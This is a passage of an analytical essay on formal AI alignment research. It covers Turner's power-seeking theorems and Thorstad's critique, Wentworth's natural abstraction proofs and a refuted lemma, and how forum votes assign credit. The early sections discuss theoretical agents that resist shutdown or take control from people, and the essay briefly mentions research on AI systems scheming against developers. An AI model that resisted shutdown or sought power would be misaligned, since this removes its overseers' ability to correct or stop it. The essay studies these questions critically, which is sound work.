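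| The system's goal is the reward its developers chose | An assumption | Not needed, but changing the setting must redirect behaviour |
| Training is about as likely to produce one rearrangement as another | No support | No support |
| Staying on leads to more outcomes that matter separately to the system | An assumption, plausible in many games | An assumption |
| Keeping options open means taking control from people | A conjecture | Speculation |

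The third row matters most. Suppose developers in the small world want the agent to accept shutdown, and nine times out of ten they succeed in giving it one of the six assignments that put shutdown first. The count is still 18 to 6, but the probability that going right is optimal is now 10 per cent. The figure of 3/4 depends on all assignments being equally likely, and the theorems don't show that training makes them so.

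Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some reassignments might be more likely than others and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In the same discussion, however, they wrote that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them". In the theorem, "generally" refers to a count of reassignments, but most readers will take it to mean most of the systems that people would build.

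The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player who runs into a ghost ends on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives could still reach thousands of different endings. AXRP host Daniel Filan asked what would happen if every game ended on an identical screen. Turner agreed that an agent maximising average reward would then have no general tendency to stay alive, but suggested that the tendency might return in very patient agents that still discount the future a little. Whether a program displays the final score should not decide whether a real AI system resists shutdown, so at least in this case the model leaves out something important.

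### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against relying on the theorems. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) questions what people infer from the theorems, not the proofs themselves. Even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, and agents who do may not go so far as to take control from humanity permanently. The argument that AI threatens human survival requires that they go that far. Thorstad gives himself as an example: money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

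A shorter paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), applies this to Turner and colleagues' theorems. The theorems concern shutdown and options, and the step from there to seizing resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues count an agent as gaining power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, even if those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales.

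Thorstad also asks what would happen if developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the left branch of the small world led to nine such end states, with independent rewards like the others, going right would be optimal with probability only 3/12, or 1/4. Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to make them safe. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between these states. That is surely right, but it means that the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

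Turner had seen a version of this problem. In 2021 he said on the AXRP podcast that realistic goals might depend on features of the world instead of giving each state its own reward. Rearranging such a goal might not produce another goal of the same kind, and then the symmetry argument could fail.

The 2026 paper adds an objection to the swaps themselves. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. Thinking of further crimes increases that proportion, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. The theorems contain no model of training, so they cannot show that an AI system's values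 are more fragile than his.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable systems will probably have good enough values. He asked OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no. A chatbot's answer to an ethical question is weak evidence of what an AI agent would do halfway through a long task. He also describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He replies that such systems are very simple and that their mistakes are far from catastrophic. But such experiments, unlike counting rearrangements, provide evidence about which goals training tends to produce. His critique removes one reason to expect power-seeking but doesn't establish how likely it is.

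The philosophy paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable. It considers the theorems valuable, but points out that they assume particular kinds of decision and a particular type of goal, in which separate rewards add up over time. It argues that results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. People could try to check whether a real system is in those circumstances.

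### What the formal version achieved

The theorems answer the complaint that fear of power-seeking comes from treating machines like people. The agents in these models have no human instincts or evolutionary history, but most reward functions still favour avoiding shutdown under the stated conditions, though a sceptic can reject those conditions.

Working out the proofs also uncovered exceptions to the claim that optimal policies tend to seek power. On AXRP, Turner described someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who can spend an extra step on an upgrade that adds that place. The upgrade increases the person's power, but someone who wants to be anywhere else should skip it and go there directly. In an example in the 2021 paper, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. Turner recalled that some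 alignment researchers had expected the claim to hold without exceptions and became suspicious of his model when it did not.

Other exceptions may be useful in practice. If an agent's goal can assign a value to every complete history of its actions and observations, not only to outcomes, then as many goals favour going left as going right, at least when actions have predictable results. An agent that chooses each action by predicting whether a person would approve of it might also not tend to seek power, though Turner had not made a full case for this. He told Filan that most people in the field already accepted the conclusion, and that one purpose of the formal work was to find where developers could break the argument. He also said the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of the risk from real AI systems.

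Another reason Turner gave for writing such papers was that publishing at mainstream conferences has some persuasive value. A fellow researcher later told him that a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for machine learning researchers than Omohundro's essay. Those readers may have had good reason to prefer exact claims. But by Turner's own account, the theorem should not make them much more worried about real systems, so a researcher who does become more worried after seeing it has been persuaded partly by the formal presentation or the approval of NeurIPS.

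### Turner looks back

Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 and published a list of his mistakes. When he started in alignment, he felt insecure about his credentials and decided to become respected first, since other people's feedback seemed a better guide than his own taste. He wrote that he had focused on seeming "smart and defensible". He had worried about upvotes, winning arguments, and someone tearing apart one of his posts in a comment. He also listed as a mistake staying with comfortable, well-defined problems because proving new theorems felt good, whether or not they were important for alignment. He thought he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier.

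Looking back again in October 2024, Turner was proud of his thesis and the 281 theorems he had proved in it, but he now thought that the power-seeking papers had wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, rewards determine how the training process adjusts a network, and the finished network need not be trying to obtain them. He wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, so that it would stop misleading people into using optimal policies to forecast what trained systems will do. He thinks the 2022 paper makes this mistake to a lesser extent, and he has since added disclaimers to the earlier one.

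This is rare first-hand evidence about motive, but it is easy to read too much into it. Turner described a wish for approval and a pleasure in proving things, and only the wish for approval is an incentive that readers or funders create. He did not say that he chose theorems because they won upvotes, though the two may well be connected, since proofs are attractive to publish for someone who dreads criticism. He also had a real puzzle to solve. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, was among his supporters, but nothing in his account suggests that it asked for theorems. He wrote the 2022 list just after becoming excited about a different approach to alignment, when his earlier work may have looked worse to him. One colleague disagreed with him, replying that his formal account of power-seeking might yet help people design systems that have no incentive to seek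 power.

None of this bears on whether the theorems are true. In the small world, 18 of the 24 assignments favour going right, whatever Turner hoped to gain by proving the general result. He imagines a retraction because a linking assumption is false, and he has not withdrawn any of the proofs. Someone with no interest in upvotes could have proved the same theorems and made the same assumption.

The assumption also remained after many people had given feedback. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues thank 29 people by name, as well as the anonymous reviewers. Some of these people may have questioned whether a trained network pursues its reward, but by Turner's account the paper still assumed that it does. A reader could have checked every proof without finding the problem, because the proofs start with an agent that already has a reward function as its goal.

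## The dispute over proofs in natural abstractions research

Turner wrote out his proofs in full, but they rested on a questionable assumption. By contrast, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on grants outside academia, published theorems with only sketched proofs on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work. In 2023 three reviewers objected that casual readers could easily get a wrong impression of what he had shown, and he replied that complete proofs at that stage would have been a mistake. The evidence in this case is what the two sides wrote and mathematics that anyone can check, including a theorem that failed in 2025.

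### The hypothesis and the Telephone theorem

According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, small summaries capture most of what matters about large physical systems, and many different minds learn to use the same summaries. For example, almost anyone who deals with gears tracks how fast they turn, but nobody tracks every atom. Wentworth's explanation is that the speed of rotation is redundant information. You can work it out from any small patch of the gear, whereas you can't work out the motion of a single atom from the far side. If AI systems form the same concepts as people, alignment becomes easier, because developers could look inside a network for a concept they already understand and perhaps direct the system towards it.

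Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separated two claims that readers tended to conflate. The first is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of information that many parts of a system carry. Wentworth regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly empirical, and he developed much of the mathematics to make testing it computationally feasible.

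His best-known result, the Telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor, as in the children's game of passing on a whispered message. Information about X₀ can be lost at any step but never regained, so the amount that remains falls towards some limit. According to the theorem, summaries of what each variable reveals about X₀ settle on a fixed quantity. Wentworth takes this to mean that the chain eventually either preserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely.

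Suppose the message is two binary digits, and each player passes on the first digit perfectly but gets the second wrong 10 per cent of the time. After ten players the second digit is correct with probability (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 55 per cent, and after twenty it is little better than chance. The first digit stays correct however long the chain is, so in the limit the summary is just that digit.

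### What the theorems left unproved

Chan and colleagues wrote out full proofs of the Telephone theorem and of a second result, which describes the form a probability distribution must take when a small summary of a system exists. Both results had been public for about a year and a half without full proofs. Wentworth had written in another post that he was ignoring some subtleties and "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

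Some of the unfinished mathematics was wrong. Wentworth told the reviewers that one proof he had been counting on had failed, and that he now thought the statement it was meant to prove was 80 per cent likely to be false. He also said that the proof sketch for the first theorem in his post on redundant information was incorrect, and that the theorem might not be true.

The reviewers were more concerned about what people would infer from the theorems. None of the theorems showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, and none picked out individual concepts. For example, a gear's temperature and its speed are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and nobody thinks in terms of such sums.

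The theorems also did not show that the summaries are small. Wentworth had claimed that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He wrote that this was "now basically proven" if his proofs held up, but noted in the next sentence that he had not yet dealt with the number of dimensions, which was the point of the claim. The Telephone theorem holds even when players pass on a million digits without error, in which case the summary is as long as the message.

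The theorem also doesn't describe what happens at any finite distance. If each player gets the second digit wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, it still has a 91 per cent chance of being correct after a hundred players. The digit is well worth knowing at that point, but under the theorem it counts as lost information because errors eventually erase it. Chan and colleagues pointed out that most useful concepts are like this. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy.

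This is close to the slippage between words and symbols that Romer criticized in economics, although Wentworth was open about some of the gaps. An appendix to the review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, uses the Telephone theorem as a case study in separating what a theorem implies from what people read into it. One of the three reviewers later recalled that many junior researchers had been excited about the work and that some had overestimated its progress. This is one person's impression, and it does not show that the theorems caused the excitement.

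### Two descriptions of two particles

All of Wentworth's definitions began by dividing a system into parts. Chan and colleagues used an example to show how much depends on the division. Two particles lie on a line, and their positions are either both positive or both negative. Either position is enough to determine the sign of the other, so the sign is redundant information. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other, and that description doesn't have this redundancy.

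A version with numbers shows that it can vanish completely. Let a coin toss put both particles near +10 or both near −10, and let each then stray from that point by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

x₁ = 10s + e₁ and x₂ = 10s + e₂, where s is +1 or −1

Either position reveals the toss almost with certainty, so the two positions share one bit of information. Now switch to the centre of mass, m, and the displacement, d:

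m = 10s + (e₁ + e₂)/2 and d = e₂ − e₁

The toss cancels out of d. The sum and difference of two independent draws from the same bell curve are also independent, so knowing d doesn't help predict m. The shared information has dropped from one bit to zero, even though m and d together still determine the positions.

Whether the toss counts as a natural abstraction therefore depends on the coordinates, and the theory needs a rule for choosing them. Wentworth replied in the comments on the review that the rule comes from physics. He argued that because causes act locally, it makes sense to divide the world into local patches and avoid variables that mix the states of distant ones. He added that a creature's senses will not usually mix them either. Erik Jenner, who had written most of the review, was tentatively sceptical. It seemed to him very reasonable to describe many particles by their centre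 of mass and their positions relative to it, although this mixes the positions of all the particles.

### Wentworth's case against early proofs

Wentworth agreed with the reviewers that the theory should deal with finite systems, and said this was one reason he had not written full proofs. He did not yet know how best to handle finite approximations, so he had sketched his arguments at the level of detail he expected to survive the move to finite systems. His rule was to add formalism only when it was the right formalism. On this view, there was little reason to polish a proof about infinitely long chains when he expected to replace the theorem.

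He also blamed academia, where he thought researchers are under pressure to make their work more defensible against criticism than is good for finding the truth. A researcher with a promising sketch will add whatever definitions turn it into a full proof, even if those definitions match reality badly. Experimenters similarly aim for results that nobody can fault when a rougher experiment would have taught them more. Wentworth was trying to find the right pieces quickly, and he saw little point in helping people find errors in formal set-ups he already doubted.

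He did concede the point about "basically proven". He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had relied on an intuition from physics that perfectly conserved quantities are few. He now thought this was arguably not true in general.

His argument for sketching does not support the overstated claim. Good reasons to postpone a proof are also reasons to tell readers that it is missing. The informal style probably made the mistake easier to make, because a formal statement would have had to give a number for the summary's size.

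Jenner agreed with much of the criticism of academia. He admitted that he had put things in some of his own papers purely for defensibility, although they made no sense as a way of finding the truth. This admission is useful evidence because Jenner was the one asking for more precision, but he did not say whether those things were theorems, experiments or something else. He still thought research should be more precise than Wentworth did. He believed researchers can be precise without drifting towards the wrong questions, even if many academics don't manage it. He also described the opposite failure, in which people think constantly about important problems but never produce a result that anyone can use.

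Jenner and Wentworth disagreed less than their exchange might suggest. The review's appendix had already advised people to work on the open conceptual problems, such as finite systems, before formalising the existing definitions further. Most of Wentworth's posts had given Jenner the impression that much of the theoretical work was finished, so he had not realised that Wentworth regarded his results as so provisional.

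### A precise claim and its counterexample

Chan and colleagues had argued that critics of a vague claim have to refute every reading of it, while a single counterexample is enough to refute a precise one. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell provided a good test of this argument in 2025.

By then they were working with "natural latents". A latent is a quantity that a modeller infers rather than observes, such as the coin toss behind the two particles. It is natural if, once it is known, neither observation gives further information about the other (mediation), and if either observation alone is enough to reveal it (redundancy). The toss meets both conditions for the positions x₁ and x₂, at least to a very close approximation.

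Wentworth and Lorell also had a looser, "stochastic" definition. Suppose someone pairs the coin toss with the result of an unrelated die roll. The pair meets this definition because it still accounts for everything the particles share, and anyone who has seen one particle learns nothing more about the pair from the other. But the die roll can't be worked out from either particle. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one, which can be worked out from either observation alone. In this example, it is the coin toss without the die roll. The conjecture is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly but very hard when they hold only approximately, which is nearly always the case in practice.

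They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. In August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work" on natural latents. The proof relied on a lemma from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The lemma stated that when a modeller replaces a latent with a fresh random draw based on only one of the observations, the redundancy error is at most nine times what it was before.

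About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold. Further cases showed that it can grow by any factor, so a constant larger than nine would not help. The mistake was in an approximation. Wentworth and Lorell had shrunk the differences between probabilities until they were tiny, then dropped terms they expected to become negligible. The approximation needed the ratio between the probabilities to be close to 1, which shrinking the differences does not guarantee. For example, dividing probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 by a million makes the gap between them tiny but still leaves one four times the other.

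Both pairs had already seen numbers that broke the bound, and both had attributed them to rounding errors in their software. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. The results could count as evidence against the lemma only because its bound included a specific number, nine. After checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80 per cent sure it was fatal to a large part of their theory.

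Later events partly support Wentworth's side of the argument. At the end of October, Lorell proved a similar lemma by measuring error with a different formula. He wrote that he was not sure whether the switch was acceptable and wanted a better justification for it. Wentworth had described the danger of choosing a definition because it makes the proof work in 2023, though Lorell told readers that he was doing this.

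In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof of the original conjecture, produced with help from language models. It guarantees a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, the bound allows an error of almost 1.8 bits, more than the one bit of information in a fair coin toss. Other people soon reduced the constant to 96, which would allow about 0.1 bits. An exact question with a number to improve can attract a lot of effort for that reason alone. One of the people working on these improvements remarked that the problem was not particularly important to the wider research programme.

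Wentworth's intuitions therefore have a mixed record. He was right about the conjecture, wrong about the lemma, and arguably wrong about the size of summaries. Because he and Lorell had stated the lemma exactly, people outside the project found his error within about two months.

### How far the theory has come

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the fullest formal account, and its main theorem does not use the failed lemma. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

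The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Anything that can be learned from either observation alone is information they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. For the converse, suppose that any latent Bob could choose determines Alice's. Bob could choose X₁, since it accounts for whatever it has in common with X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which gives the redundancy condition.

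This version addresses the complaint about infinite limits because it has error bounds for finite cases. For example, suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another thousand times. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

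Outsiders can also now check the work, which would have been difficult with the 2021 posts. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a different proof of the paper's first theorem, one that a reader worked out as an exercise.

The paper also illustrates a drawback of formalising too early. In an online introduction to *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell called their paper from a year earlier mediocre, mainly because they had built it on the stochastic definition, which gave weaker guarantees and meant they had to attach a confusing caveat to everything. They had known that the deterministic definition was cleaner but had worried that it would apply to fewer real cases. The formal version therefore committed them to the wrong definition for a while, but the caveat kept the problem visible, and they rewrote the paper.

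The two-particle problem remains, but the theorem now explicitly assumes that the agents can agree on some way of dividing what they observe. If Alice thinks in positions while Bob thinks in centres of mass and displacements, the theorem does not apply. Wentworth and Lorell say their results suggest that many kinds of minds will converge on natural latents, but they give intuitive reasons for this rather than a proof.

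They also leave open a computational problem that Chan and colleagues had raised. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover all the information in an encrypted message, but an eavesdropper with limited computing power could not. Similarly, Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's that nobody can feasibly compute. A developer who wants to read an AI system's concepts needs a translation that can be computed in practice.

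Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation makes progress on separating one concept from another. It allows many latents, each shared by a particular group of observations, and gives conditions under which two modellers' latents correspond. Other researchers have since shown that the exact agreement result for natural latents is a special case. Condensation also takes the division into observations as given.

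### The wider case for theorems

The case for mathematical alignment research does not depend on this one programme. An experiment shows how a particular system behaves, whereas a theorem covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems too capable to test safely. Defenders add that experimental researchers often study problems that theorists described years earlier, and that nobody knows how soon such capable systems will arrive. Theory is also cheap to fund, and many people who are good at it would not be running machine learning experiments instead.

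Sceptics reply that real systems tend to break a proof's conditions. For example, a proof that training produces a safe system might assume that training is smooth. Real training moves in steps, and one step could carry a network past the point where it would have turned towards safety under that assumption. Finding the right theorem may also be harder than proving it. Practice often comes well before theory, as when people gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out the mathematics of probability.

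The best answer to these objections is to begin with weak assumptions, check each result against real systems, and only then build on it. Natural abstractions research has been slow to do the checking. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth was optimistic about running experiments soon, but in March 2023 Chan and colleagues could find no major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth had by then run some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the post announcing their 2025 proof, he and Lorell described a fairly easy way to look for stochastic natural latents in a dataset, by searching for three variables such that knowing any one of them makes the other two independent.

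## Votes and standing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Wentworth published his theorems on LessWrong, where readers, by voting, do much of the sorting that editors and referees do for a journal. As a doctoral student, Turner worried about these votes. There is little evidence about what earns votes, and it consists of the forums' own rules, users' remarks about how they read and vote, and a study of a different website.

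### What a vote is worth

A LessWrong reader can give a post a normal vote or a strong one. The weight of the vote depends on the reader's karma, which is the total of other people's votes on the reader's posts and comments. According to an explanatory page by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 points from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. The weight of a strong vote varies much more.

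| Voter's karma | Points from a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 (the maximum) |

One strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma counts as much as normal votes from nine newcomers, which makes scores hard to interpret. A post could reach 121 points because 121 newcomers liked it, or because 15 established users did, 13 with strong votes worth 9 points each and two with normal votes worth 2 points each.

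Someone who worked on the weighted voting system has defended it by arguing that elsewhere on the internet, the people who arrive when a topic becomes popular dominate the voting. Weighting does protect regular users from this, but users gain voting power by writing things that other users like, on any subject. Someone who earned 10,000 karma with essays about forecasting can give 9 points to a theorem about agency.

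The site's guidance is that an upvote means "I want to see more of this", and voters don't have to judge whether a post is correct. A reader who wants more mathematics can therefore sincerely upvote a mathematical post without having followed any of it.

### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a more selective site, in 2018. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, but only members can post to it without review. According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, there were about 50 to 100 members, who could also promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. The FAQ describes "distributed rating of quality" as a form of peer review and lists it, along with immediate publication, among the advantages of a forum over journals and conferences. The team is likely to invite someone to become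 a member only after several members are excited about their work, even if that person works on alignment professionally.

In *The alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, one researcher complained of applying for membership three times and hearing back only through a personal connection. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum, and warned that a system so dependent on trust could look like an old boys' club. Someone on the forum's team apologised for the confusion but defended the high bar, explaining that members are more like curators than authors, so the team invites only people it trusts who have a long record of work it thinks is good. Almost all the researchers the team consulted before setting up the forum had said they would not take part in an open one, because discussion on open forums is usually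 poor.

In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, someone who had approved three or four applications listed the usual routes. Applicants could write good LessWrong comments that members promoted, be known to the approver for good alignment work, or attend certain events.

### How a theorem can gain credit unchecked

Suppose an author posts a proof on LessWrong, and perhaps only a dozen people can check it. Readers who like the subject or trust the author upvote it. Members use the score to help decide whether to promote the post to the Alignment Forum, as the forum's team acknowledged in its reply to the complaint. Once it is there, people are more comfortable linking to it because they generally assume that the forum's posts are of high quality. The promotion also counts in the author's favour when the team considers new members, and a new member can promote other people's proofs.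 Someone may check the mathematics at any stage, but the procedure doesn't require it.

This credit can reach employers and funders because some of them read the posts. According to the FAQ, the members in 2021 were researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy (a major funder of alignment research), along with their collaborators. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair says that when choosing people for Dovetail, his new research team, he found it much easier to consider someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet", whom he would first have to vet.

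Altair was talking about acquaintance, not karma, and no employer or grantmaker seems to have published a rule that uses karma. A high score may not be necessary to build a reputation. One LessWrong user, whose inconclusive literature reviews usually score between 40 and 70 points, reported that people often ask for more of them and assumed these dull posts had helped build the necessary reputation. People who commission research may remember a useful post that most voters ignored.

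Standing may also change what an author gets credit for. In *Building Status in an Online Community*, Smirnova, Reitzig and Sorenson (2022) studied nine years of posts by 30,418 users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the results. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Gaining Status in an Online Community*, newcomers gained status mainly by asking questions, which are easy to judge. Users in the middle of the hierarchy needed to give good answers, which take more expertise to judge. Comments on other people's posts are harder still to judge, and they raised a user's status only once it was already fairly high. When a user was near the top, others treated the difficulty of judging that user's contributions as further evidence of their value.

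If LessWrong works in the same way, a theorem that few people can check would earn more credit for a well-known researcher than for a beginner. That would weaken the incentive to appear rigorous for beginners, who most need a first grant, though they might still copy the style of researchers they admire. But the comparison with Stack Overflow is loose, because its comments are nothing like proofs and a programmer can often test an answer by running the code.

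### The comment on Krueger's post

The most direct claim that the forums reward unhelpful mathematics comes from a comment on one of David Krueger's posts. On 3 September 2022, about a year after becoming an assistant professor at Cambridge, Krueger published an update to *AI x-risk reduction*, his earlier explanation of why he chose academia over industry. He wrote that the two forums lack machine learning's established standards of rigor. He had heard that trends, personality and celebrity therefore had too much influence on which research the field admired.

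One commenter added that the field was growing rapidly and that people could gain a lot of status by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. The commenter argued that, without rigor or agreed measures of progress, researchers have an incentive to announce new research directions, coin terms for them, and use mathematics that impresses readers but is "too low-level to yield a useful claim". The commenter also saw incentives to rely on complex philosophical insights without empirical work and to seek the approval of insiders. Citing Lipton and Steinhardt's paper, the commenter expected the forums to reproduce many of the failures it describes.

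The comment is a forecast and cites no posts as examples. It also treats unsupported philosophy as being as great a danger as unhelpful mathematics, so it is weak evidence that formalism has a special advantage.

The commenter also saw reason for optimism in that most people in the community believe they are working on the most important research question of all time, and would not publish something merely to advance their careers if it drew effort away from better ideas. The commenter wondered whether environmental science, another field whose researchers hope to save the world, had avoided these problems.

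Caring about the outcome should discourage people from publishing work they know is useless, but it does much less to stop them from publishing work whose value they overestimate. Wentworth, for example, appears to have sincerely believed that his lemma would support a large part of his theory.

In the discussion under Krueger's post, one participant argued that the forums need a standard of clarity. The participant said rigor is often a useful proxy for clarity, but that people should be careful about rewarding proxies. This is similar to the worry about theorems as signals, since researchers asked for proofs may produce them without making their claims clearer.

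Krueger, who wanted more formality, answered that rigor and clarity are more alike than this suggests. He described rigor as either formal definitions and proofs or well-run and well-described experiments, and thought it hard to be really clear about many questions without one or the other. He complained that LessWrong users had endorsed arguments that depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents", but he thought many of these arguments contained important intuitions that suitable formal work could rescue. Another participant suggested that a very new idea can be loose, but that researchers should formalise or test it once a large literature exists and people keep talking past each other.

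Superfluous mathematics also had a less cynical explanation. One participant observed that clear conceptual prose is very hard to write, and that many people attempting it in alignment have little practice because they come from fields where proofs or experiments are the norm. Someone with that background might add a theorem out of habit, even if nobody on the forum gave extra credit for it.

### Who reads the proofs?

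A LessWrong user once asked whether keeping up with all the promising formal alignment research, meaning work with at least some mathematical proofs, was part of anybody's full-time job. By "promising", the user mostly meant free of obvious beginners' mistakes. The user asked because the field was fairly small, yet it was no longer clear that any one person understood all of it. As an example, the user mentioned that Nate Soares, a prominent alignment researcher, had described Wentworth's work, and Wentworth had replied that the description misstated his current priorities.

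No one in the surviving replies names a person with such a job. One person asked why the question was limited to mathematics, since they thought the search for formal proofs of safety had failed and was probably hopeless. They also thought that adding a mathematical gloss to ideas from machine learning and psychology was more often confusing than enlightening.

A forum question that attracts few replies doesn't prove that nobody does the job, since a suitable person may have missed it. But there is other evidence that readers are scarce. In the discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a participant said that the largest number of full-time staff at technical safety organisations work on empirical topics such as language model alignment and resistance to misuse. Many of them could learn to read a paper on natural latents, but they have little professional reason to spend a week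 on it.

The shortage affects authors with good theorems as well as bad ones. If nobody checks the theorems, careful authors get no more credit than careless ones, and Romer feared that serious mathematics would disappear under that condition. The natural latents lemma found capable readers, but its authors were well known and had offered a bounty on a related problem, and an unknown author's lemma might have gone unread.

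### Do votes favour essays?

Several users think LessWrong's voters have the opposite bias and give too little credit to technical work. One illustrated this with a list of imaginary posts about hitting a target, in which a fictional allegory about targets scored 500 points and a report of hitting the target scored 40. The user argued that anyone who attempts something specific has to meet a much higher standard than someone who writes about the problem in general.

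The replies offered several explanations. One was that far more people want to read about alignment than work on it. All of them can follow a list of reasons why advanced AI might kill everyone, but a post about a new method for making networks more robust mainly interests specialists. Another was that people generally get more status for framing a problem than for filling in the details. Somebody answered that new frames may be what a young field needs, in which case the voters are right. A sceptic suspected survivorship bias, because the many general posts that fail get so little attention that people forget them. This person estimated that decent posts about concrete work tend to get around 50 points even when nobody comments.

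These complaints are mostly about concrete work, which includes experiments as well as proofs. But one reader discussed formal posts directly, such as those on infra-Bayesianism, a highly mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. This reader thought such posts get few comments because even people who finish them don't feel competent to say anything useful, and the lack of comments discourages others. The reader still enjoyed these posts and upvoted them.

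That is only one person's account, but it shows how both sides could be partly right. A dense post may score lower than an essay and still get votes from people who can't evaluate it. Its author then gets encouragement without learning whether the proof is correct.

The most popular posts also suggest that an author doesn't need theorems to succeed. The 2021 FAQ gives three examples of top-voted posts on the Alignment Forum: *What failure looks like*, *Are we in an AI overhang?* and *Embedded Agents*. All three are discursive, although the last introduces a heavily mathematical research programme. These voters may have behaved like the biologists who cited equation-heavy papers less often.

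A better test would compare proof-heavy and discursive posts by the same authors, which would partly control for reputation. Nobody seems to have published one, and a handful of pairs would prove very little, because total karma depends on both the number of readers and how much they approve. Suppose 1,000 people open an essay and 10 per cent of them give it 2 points each, while 100 people open a proof and half of them do the same. The essay scores 200 and the proof scores 100, although the proof's readers were five times as likely to vote for it. Judged by karma alone, the mathematics would seem to have halved the author's credit. But the proof might still have helped the author's career more if its readers included the people who award grants in that area.

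### Leaving peer review behind

Researchers who publish on a forum don't have to satisfy a conference reviewer who expects equations. They can also publish sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Safety researchers outside academia gave Krueger less flattering reasons for avoiding conferences, saying that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

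Transformer argues that these researchers escaped the delays of academia but lost some of its outside scrutiny. In a small community whose members often work, live and socialise together, a few ideas can come to dominate, and people may mistake agreement for truth. The article also notes that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is Transformer's own main funder.

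Transformer's reporting supports the claim that a new pressure has replaced the old one, but it doesn't show that the new pressure favours mathematics. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this field misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The article's other example is research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, where critics fear that a close-knit group of researchers reads too much into its results. Both fields are mainly experimental. An insular community could come to favour striking experiments just as easily as theorems.

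Insularity can also lead to duplicated work, a cost that has little to do with appearances. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. An outside reviewer without time to check every result may still recognise an old idea under a new name.

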